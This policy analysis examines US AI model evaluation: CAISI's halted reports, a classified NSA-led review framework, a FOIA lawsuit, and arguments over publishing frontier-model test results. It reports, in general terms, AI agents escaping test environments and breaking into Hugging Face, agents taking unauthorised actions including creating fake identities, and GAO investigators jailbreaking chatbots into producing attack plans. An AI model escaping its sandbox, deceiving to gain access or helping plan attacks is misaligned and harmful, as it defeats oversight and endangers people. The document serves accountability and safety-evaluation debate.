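The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who had both pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. It quoted no explanation from Cairncross. Its sources said that some officials took the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and that others in the administration were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House national security memo published in the same week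 as the order fits the first reading, since its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

In the week before the Journal's story, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. The Journal's sources said OpenAI and other companies had also talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. None of this was a request for CAISI to resume publishing, and a developer could prefer an evaluator it already knows while being content for the results to stay private.

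David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, and other White House advisers warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. The Journal didn't report that Sacks took a position on publishing the results.

Budd was the most direct about publication. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also supported the NSA's role, calling its cyber expertise critical, and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together.

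Under that wording, the administration decides what is possible. The title of the press release from Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits the qualification. Kratsios told lawmakers in July that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), but more money alone would not bring the reports back.

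### The unreleased framework

The executive order also gave the administration 60 days to create the voluntary framework for early government access to models. Developers would work with the government to determine whether a model was a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. Selected "trusted partners" could also get early access. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe its contents. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said that just because things are unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". As of 10 September, the White House still hadn't released the framework, according to CBS News (2026).

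The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation process need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to withhold test questions and the scores that trigger a review, but a weaker reason to withhold the procedure, such as how a company submits a model, how long the review takes and how the government chooses the partners who get early access.

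The secrecy also went further than it had in June, because the framework contains the rules for reviewing models, whereas CAISI's assessments were findings about particular models. Companies without a copy of the framework can't know what the government would expect of them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleges that officials shared it with a select group of AI companies.

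### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington.

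Protect Democracy wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for access to models and the legal authority behind the arrangement. It said it wasn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. NIST and CAISI are not defendants, and the suit doesn't ask for CAISI's unpublished assessments or any record of the June instruction, so a complete victory would not reveal them.

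Protect Democracy's main argument for speed was that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. If the case moved at the usual pace, the government might review several models before anyone outside saw the rules. Protect Democracy also compared the government's silence with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluation organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed analyses by 26 August. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on this kind of failure couldn't know whether the government's review tested for it.

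Allen (2026) goes further and claims, in the organisation's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The available evidence doesn't show that the framework does this, since the order calls it voluntary and the framework's text is secret. But developers may have less choice than "voluntary" suggests. The June directive to Anthropic cut off worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted its restrictions only on 30 June. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review would probably take that into account.

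Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over all non-exempt records by 30 September. Instead, the two sides filed a joint report on 15 September that narrowed the request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in July.

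The answer came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and the index that accompanied it, which lists each withheld record without revealing its contents. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

- A seven-page document dated 31 July, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
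- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. The government cited this as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages and dated 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners who could use a covered model before its release.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the documents despite a September agreement. That may be a little unfair to the government, because Bot Mutiny describes the September filing only as a narrowing of the request, and an agency can agree to process fewer records without promising to release them. Still, the plaintiffs gave up part of their request and received only the index.

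The government's reasons for withholding the framework are open to challenge. It cited Exemption 1, which protects properly classified national security information, and the letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Less than three months earlier, the White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. Either someone had classified it since, or the official was wrong or speaking loosely. The government also cited Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The protection for deliberations suits a draft executive order much better than a finished framework, especially one that officials had already given to companies, though the government may have been relying on the protection for presidential communications. It also cited Exemption 3, on the basis of a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity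 information.

For the messages about trusted partners, the government gave a more specific reason: the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. A company has an interest in keeping its customer list from competitors.

The index shows that the messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners for early access before they had finished the rules. It lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

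### Questions from Congress

Congress has had trouble getting information too. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for lawmakers and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Members have therefore had to request information by letter.

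Five Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner of Virginia and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote to senior officials on 3 August, asking them to explain within 30 days how the administration limits access to advanced models. They wanted the explanation to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the senators argued that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, which customers might see as less likely to disappear without warning. They also asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law. The letter was about access to models and the rules for reviewing them, not the halt to CAISI's reports.

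Ro Khanna's letter of 13 August to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, came closer to addressing the halt in publishing. Khanna is a California Democrat and his party's senior member on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he asked about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and why it had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI had measured this in its earlier work on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. Khanna also cited the cyber findings in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and wrote that the model had escaped a testing environment in August.

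CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research by 8 November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The article mentions the questions from Congress but reports no answer to them. The White House didn't respond to AP's specific questions about the center. It sent a statement about the Super Intelligence Force, a new body Trump had set up to oversee AI policy, and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers. The draft that CAISI released on 24 November was guidance on measuring uplift, not an assessment of a model.

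## Should governments publish what they find about frontier models?

CAISI had still not resumed publishing its model assessments by 18 November 2026, when Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published test results showing that it had got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. The GAO withheld the prompts that had worked and didn't say which chatbot had produced which plan.

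Most arguments about publication apply to only part of what a test produces. For example, publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, but that is not a reason to withhold a score.

### What GAO released and what it held back

At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, without the developers' knowledge. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the prompts triggered safeguards on all four, but investigators got past them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

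GAO then had experts check the plans, and a bomb squad commander confirmed that the device in one recipe would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. MeriTalk reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. The tests are therefore good evidence that a persistent user could get past the safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much the chatbots added to what that user could have found anyway.

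The public report labels the chatbots Platforms A to D. It names general types of jailbreak, such as role-playing and a series of harmless-looking steps, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. It leaves out the exact prompts and the specific "recipes" for the attacks. GAO's Kevin Walsh gave safety as the reason in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, and told Cybernews that staff had held a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all.

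Readers lose less from the labels than they might think. Each chatbot faced only one scenario, so a ranking would have confused the quality of a chatbot's safeguards with the difficulty of its task. GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

Unlike AISI and CAISI, GAO also had no access agreement that an unhappy developer could end, because it tested products that any customer could use.

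### The case for publishing

**Buyers and defenders can act on the results.** Businesses can choose models better, and network operators can better decide which attacks to prepare for, if they know what models can do. Developers are not neutral sources about their own products, so a government that holds independent results should release them. Senator Budd made part of this argument when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish.

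The best objection to publishing is that most published results are too general to change a decision. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. The advice was sensible, but organisations didn't need a new test to know it. The objection is less convincing about buyers than about defenders, because buyers need to know how one product differs from another. If the case for publishing succeeds, it rules out keeping everything private. Aggregate results may be enough for defenders, but buyers need results that name the product, and neither group needs the test questions.

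**Outsiders can find errors in the tests.** Every test has flaws, and its designers are likely to miss some of them. For example, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that a test that checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Outsiders can't catch the flaws that designers miss without seeing how the test worked, so evaluators should publish their methods along with their scores.

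Outside researchers can correct for problems in a benchmark more easily when its details are public. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. One was CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws. The researchers found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague for a fair test, and lowered the maximum score to match. Another was the private benchmark of a security company, XBOW. The researchers couldn't confirm any further details about it, so they had to use XBOW's numbers as they stood.

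Instead of publishing a test, evaluators could show it to a few independent reviewers who agree to keep it secret. This would work particularly well in biology and chemistry, where a small number of specialists could find most of the mistakes. A government body should not publish a score without explaining its method, but it can keep its questions private if someone independent has examined them.

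**The public can judge companies and government.** Merve Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that officials and companies make decisions about AI that affect everyone, and that people can't hold them to account for decisions they don't know about. She concludes that the government should have set up a public standard for evaluating models. She points to drug approvals and environmental permits, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders examine what officials did.

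Supporters of secrecy can answer that elected representatives could oversee AI evaluations on the public's behalf, as they do intelligence work. That would require lawmakers to receive the findings, and they have struggled to get even basic answers about the American program.

Publication also exposes the evaluator's failures. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests. One agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026). An office that could keep such an episode private would be tempted to do so. Hickok's argument favours named results and excludes secret criteria for deciding which models get extra scrutiny, but it is compatible with keeping test questions secret.

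**Published findings are harder to alter or bury.** An evaluation body's superiors may dislike what it finds, and they can easily suppress a finding if nobody outside knows it exists. Critics who spoke to AP feared that officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, may have withheld a study for political reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia as part of a NIST program. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and reportedly found that parts of NIST's own risk framework were too vague to be useful. NIST never published the finished report. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI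 vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too.

The argument's weakness is that a habit of publishing gives little protection, because whoever is in charge can end it. Political pressure may also shift to an earlier stage, such as the choice of models to test. The argument better supports a duty to publish on a known schedule. It rules out reporting only in private, and it counts somewhat against publishing aggregate results, because an average can hide a bad score.

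**Other researchers and countries can build on the work.** Research moves faster when people can use each other's results, and a government evaluator with special access has results that nobody else can produce. This was Budd's other reason for wanting CAISI's work published. For its study, Epoch took many of AISI's scores from the institute's published charts and used them in an index that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch had to leave out one AISI result because the institute had reported how often the model finished the exercise but not how far it got on average.

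Governments could get some of this benefit by sharing results privately with allies, but Epoch and most universities would then probably have seen nothing. The argument holds only if governments publish named scores in a form that others can reuse, but they don't have to release the tasks.

### The case for withholding

**A report can help attackers.** GAO kept its prompts secret because others could use them to repeat its experiment. A bypass that worked for an investigator will work for a terrorist until the developer blocks it. A public report reveals the bypass to both the terrorist and the developer, so publishing it does more harm than good if the terrorist can act first.

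GAO used common techniques, so a determined attacker could probably have found something similar elsewhere. That defense of publishing fails when evaluators have discovered a new bypass. Attackers can also learn which product to try first from a result that names one with weak safeguards, even if the result includes no prompts.

This argument rules out publishing prompts and attack steps, and it supports a delay before naming a product with weak safeguards. It allows publishing scores on what a model can do, because knowing that a model is good at hacking doesn't give anyone a way past its refusals. Open-weight models are a special case because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting for a fix could therefore delay disclosure indefinitely, while businesses that run the model don't know about the weakness.

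**Publishing test tasks can make the test unreliable.** If the questions and answers are online, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Evaluators call this contamination, and they should keep the questions secret to avoid it.

Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of a test's tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them. If the memorised tasks are as hard as the rest, its score will be *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks, and has memorised a fifth of them, will score 52%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of safeguards, memorisation could make it look safer than it is, because a developer might train the model to refuse the exact questions on the test while it still answers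 similar ones.

Contamination is one reason AISI keeps its most sensitive questions private. Evaluators can replace published tasks with new ones, but writing them is expensive. They can also publish a few sample questions and release old tests once they no longer use them. Contamination is a good reason to withhold questions still in use and their answers, but not a score, a description of the test, or the name of the model.

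**Publishing may reveal secrets to rivals.** A detailed report could give away what evaluators learn about unreleased products or, in some cases, government intelligence about adversaries. AISI says that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. Even Hickok, who opposes the secrecy of the American system, accepts that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

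This argument is persuasive for tasks based on intelligence and for the thresholds at which a government starts to worry. It is much less persuasive for the performance of a model already on sale, because a rival can open an account and test it. A company's interest in hiding an unreleased model's abilities also mostly ends when the model launches. The argument therefore rules out disclosing results early or revealing some methods, but it doesn't rule out publishing results for a named model after release.

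**Developers may stop sharing.** Because access is voluntary, a developer that expects embarrassing publicity may refuse to hand over its next model, leaving the government unable to test it. On this view, governments need to keep some findings secret so that developers keep giving them access.

AISI's experience in 2026 doesn't support the argument, although it follows from how voluntary agreements work. AISI published results on Mythos Preview in spring, tested a newer version in May, and disclosed the unauthorised actions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August. In December it published tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, which it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to run.

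Two companies are a small sample, though, and both have built part of their reputation on working with outside testers. High scores on hacking tests can even be good advertising. A report that a company's safeguards are worse than its competitors' would be a harder test of the relationship. This argument is at most a reason not to surprise a developer with a named result or publish its trade secrets. A government body could still publish a named report that the developer has read in advance, as long as the developer can correct facts but not veto conclusions.

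**Publishing a score too early may mislead buyers and investors.** A test covers one version of a model at one time, and companies update their products constantly, but readers tend to treat the result as a lasting fact about the product.

Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to tests of an early version. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI's scores for the model changed quickly. In its first published test, the model finished a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before,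 according to The Decoder.

The best answer to this argument is that AISI corrected the public's understanding by publishing again. If it had stayed silent, people would have relied on the company's claims and on other tests of the early version. The argument is compatible with every level of disclosure, provided that each score comes with a date, a version and a statement of its limits, and that the evaluators can afford to retest.

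### Has publication changed anyone's behaviour?

Most of the good evidence that government testing changes what developers do comes from flaws reported to them privately. Government testers found a universal jailbreak (one method that works for many kinds of request) in Anthropic's safeguards, and CyberScoop reports that it was so severe that the company restructured the whole system instead of patching it. CAISI also reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI first. These cases show that testing is useful and that developers listen, but both companies would have had the same reasons to act if the public had never heard about the flaws.

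The GAO report is harder to interpret. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests, but AI companies are always updating their products, and GAO's work may have had little to do with it. In response to GAO's tests, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and said the new model refused more often and gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that nobody outside the company has verified this. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI safety and may seek mandatory testing, either of which would be a real effect of publication.

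There is less evidence that buyers and defenders act on public results. In the letter, Budd names no business that avoided an unsafe Chinese model because of CAISI's work. Reports of serious software flaws rose in the months after Mythos Preview, but AISI's published scores probably had little to do with it. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more of these flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic had started a program that gave selected organisations access to the model, along with up to $100 million in credits, and they were using it to find flaws.

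Nobody seems to have measured how customers or network defenders respond to AISI's or CAISI's reports, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence that publication has no effect. Still, without such examples, the case for publishing currently rests more on accountability and research than on proven security gains.

### Working through a result of 3 in 10

The first Mythos Preview test is a good example because AISI published a lot about it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts. The decision about what to publish would be harder if the evaluators had also found a prompt that gets the released version past its safeguards.

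Governments should first work out what the score means. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 independent attempts, with the same chance of success each time, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%, so "30%" sounds more precise than it is. An attacker may also be able to retry. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, although on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

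The average number of steps completed is probably more informative than the number of complete successes, because it also counts the progress Mythos Preview made in the seven of its ten attempts that failed. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Readers need to know the test conditions to interpret the scores. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier than a well-defended network. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), so a higher limit might have produced a higher score. AISI disclosed both facts and concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

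A reasonable plan for releasing the results would look like this:

| Finding | Developer | Government defenders and partner institutes | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, average steps, model version, budget and limits | A few days early, to correct facts | As soon as the evaluators have checked it | When the model reaches outside customers |
| General description of the network and its missing defences | With the score | With the score | With the score |
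| Working copy of the network and its solution | Not while the test is in use | Partner institutes, in confidence | After the best models can all solve it |
| Agent software, tools and scoring rule | With the score | With the score | With the score |
| Full records of the successful attacks | With the score | With the score, for people who need them | A summary of the stages |
| Prompt that gets past the safeguards | The same day | The same day, if they can help to limit the damage | The type of bypass, after a fix or a set deadline; not the prompt itself |

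The evaluation body can publish the score without waiting for a fix, because there may be nothing to fix. A model's skill at hacking comes partly from its skill at programming, so a developer can't simply remove it. Defenders need time to prepare in any case. If the prompt also works on other companies' models, those companies should hear about it the same day as the first developer.

Evaluators should also publish results from tests that models fail. If a body publishes only alarming results, people will assume that a model it hasn't reported on is safe. AISI said that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the Cooling Tower test, but also that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

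The newer version's score of 6 in 10 needed the same care, because the two scores alone weren't enough to be sure that it had improved. If both versions had been equally good, a gap at least that large would still turn up by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, and Epoch's wider set of benchmarks, make it likely that the improvement was real.

### How far do crash tests and software flaws help?

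Supporters of publication often point to car safety. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AP contrasts this with AI, where companies mostly police themselves. The comparison shows that a government can routinely publish named results about commercial products, including results the manufacturers dislike.

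The comparison with car crash tests fails in several ways. Some AI findings would help an attacker, whereas a crash-test result doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Carmakers can also study a published test without spoiling it, because a car redesigned to do well in a frontal collision test will usually protect people better in a real one, but a model that has memorised a test's answers is no safer. And a car stays much the same after it leaves the factory, while Mythos Preview's score doubled within about a month.

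Public ratings of safeguards would put less commercial pressure on AI companies than crash-test ratings put on carmakers, because buyers would get less of the benefit. A safer car protects the buyer's own family, while a chatbot that refuses to help bombers mostly protects strangers and might be slightly more annoying to use. That would change if large customers or governments started to demand good scores.

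The other common comparison is with coordinated disclosure, the way security researchers usually report software flaws. A researcher tells the software's maker privately, gives it time, often 90 days, to release a fix, and then publishes. The delay protects users while the maker works on the fix, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem.

Reporting flaws privately before publishing them suits some of what evaluation bodies find. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were fairly conventional. They could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, and only later found a way to exploit them. That is a good reason to report even apparently harmless flaws privately first.

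The comparison with software flaws is weaker for jailbreaks. A software maker can often correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works, but an AI developer may block one jailbreak and find that a reworded version still succeeds, so the fix may be only partial. For a dangerous ability, there may be no fix to wait for, as in the 3-in-10 example. Government evaluators also have less leverage than security researchers, who can usually get the software without asking its maker and so can credibly threaten to publish. An evaluator that enforces a 90-day deadline against a developer may need access to that developer's next model soon afterwards.

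### Three ways to publish part of a finding

The simplest form of partial release, borrowed from software security, is for the body to delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. This suits a bypass of the safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can update the model for everyone at once. The delay needs a fixed deadline, or a slow developer could keep the finding secret indefinitely, and the fix needs an independent retest.

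GAO's report was delayed but had neither of those safeguards. GAO tested the models in spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, by which time the companies could say that their models had improved. Readers can't tell from such a statement whether the original attacks still worked. For findings about capabilities or open-weight models, a body that waits for a fix may never publish, so setting a publication date in advance makes more sense.

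A second design is a public summary with a restricted annex. The public gets the findings and the limits of the test, while the developer and selected officials get the prompts and records. GAO's report is close to this design and shows a practical problem with it. The detail has to reach people who can use it, because a company that can't reproduce an attack will struggle to show that it has blocked it. Scripps News reports in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked GAO in October for any more information it could share so that the company could reproduce the results.

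Readers also have to be able to assess the public summary without the annex. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't compared its results with what a person could find without AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. Both criticisms are fair, and the companies could make them because GAO had shown them its findings. Ordinary readers can't see the prompts, so they can't settle the dispute over what ChatGPT contributed. An independent reviewer with access to the annex could at least confirm that the summary matches it.

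The third design is publication by default. The body publishes a named result for every model it tests unless an official signs a statement identifying what is being withheld, the harm that publishing it would cause, and a date for reviewing the decision. Each reason should apply to specific items. For example, if the prompts would help attackers, that justifies withholding the prompts but not the rest of the result.

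This design does the most to prevent quiet suppression. Nobody outside the administration can judge the reasons for the reported instruction to CAISI or say when it will expire. Under a default rule, an official who wanted CAISI to stop publishing would have had to write those reasons down.

A policy of publishing findings by default has weaknesses. Officials can copy the same vague sentence about national security into every exception, and a body that wants to avoid trouble can simply not test a controversial model. An administration can also cancel the policy if it has no basis in law. Deciding what to release before anyone knows the results would solve part of the problem. AISI already drafts its reports before it tests a model, and the draft could list what it will publish, who gets the rest and when. An official who later wanted to withhold an embarrassing result would have to depart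 from that plan.

The three designs work better together than separately. Evaluation bodies should publish scores, test conditions and general methods by default, keep live tasks and attack records in a restricted annex, and delay publishing safeguard weaknesses, up to a deadline, when the developer can realistically fix them. Some findings would still stay secret for years, especially those that draw on intelligence. But this policy would have let CAISI go on publishing reports like the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which contained no attack instructions and described a model that anyone could already download.

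## How are these bodies tied to security and intelligence agencies today?

Most of the people who track hackers and weapons programmes work for security and intelligence agencies, so every serious evaluation body has some contact with these agencies. In Britain that contact has mostly consisted of advice and shared staff. In the United States it now includes a separate, classified testing process in which the National Security Agency (NSA) plays the leading role.

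### Four kinds of tie

From the loosest to the closest, the ties are:

- Shared advice and seconded staff. The agencies exchange expertise, issue guidance together or lend each other people. The evaluation body still picks its own tests and reports its own results.
- Joint testing. Staff from both sides work on the same evaluation, usually because one side has access to the model and the other has secret knowledge of the threat.
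- A parallel classified process. The security agency runs its own tests, with its own tasks and thresholds. The evaluation body keeps its independence but may lose its most important work.
- Direct control. A security agency chooses the evaluation body's leaders, sets its agenda or decides what it can release.

A body can have several of these ties at once, as CAISI does.

| Tie | United States | United Kingdom |
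|---|---|---|
| Shared advice and seconded staff | Guidance on AI incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA (October 2026) | The National Cyber Security Centre's review of the Zero Energy range; a former GCHQ official as AISI's interim director |
| Joint testing | The TRAINS Taskforce | Joint research with the Home Office on criminal misuse |
| Parallel classified process | The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | None publicly known |
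| Direct control | None by a security agency | None publicly known |

The last row needs a qualification for the United States. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI, according to a Commerce official cited by Reuters. That is a form of outside control, but neither man runs a security or intelligence agency.

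### The 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing of AI models between civilian and security agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, became the government's main contact for developers and took charge of voluntary tests before and after a model's release. The NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department became responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks, where much of the knowledge is secret.

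A classified cyber process was therefore American policy well before President Trump's order of June 2026. Unlike that order, Biden's memorandum required the NSA to coordinate this work with the civilian institute.

The following month, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The institute, a civilian agency, chaired the taskforce and led the joint testing. Under this arrangement, a weapons chemist at an Energy Department laboratory could help design a test or try out a model without leaving the laboratory.

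TRAINS outlasted the change of president. NIST still described it as part of CAISI's work in May 2026.

### What "unclassified" means in CAISI's mandate

When Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, he gave it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. That wording limits only the evaluations CAISI leads and does not bar it from classified work. Under the same Department of Commerce statement, CAISI is to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. NIST's agreements of May 2026 also allowed for testing in classified settings.

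Lutnick's statement also commits CAISI to work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office in the same department, so CAISI's ties to the more coercive parts of government have extended beyond intelligence agencies from the start.

The mandate left open who would lead the classified evaluations. A year later, Trump's order largely settled this for cybersecurity, and it did not choose CAISI to lead.

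### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with roughly six steps.

**Building the benchmark.** Three officials must create a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. They must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, on behalf of the Commerce Department, the director of NIST. The order lists the Treasury first, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial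 Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark.

The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A low threshold could cover most new models from the leading companies, while a high one might cover only a few each year. Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War. NIST, the government's measurement agency, isn't on this list, though the general duty to consult it still covers the whole process.

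A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the designation. The order doesn't specify which office answers, but it is presumably the NSA or someone applying the NSA's threshold. If that threshold is classified, a company may have no other way to find out whether its model is covered.

The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions to protect the developer, including rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model.

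The text does not specify what kind of access the government gets. It could be an ordinary account, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the model's weights. AISI has learned that the kind of access makes a large difference to what testers can find.

The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access, in order to protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore wants to inspect covered models and also wants some defenders to have them early.

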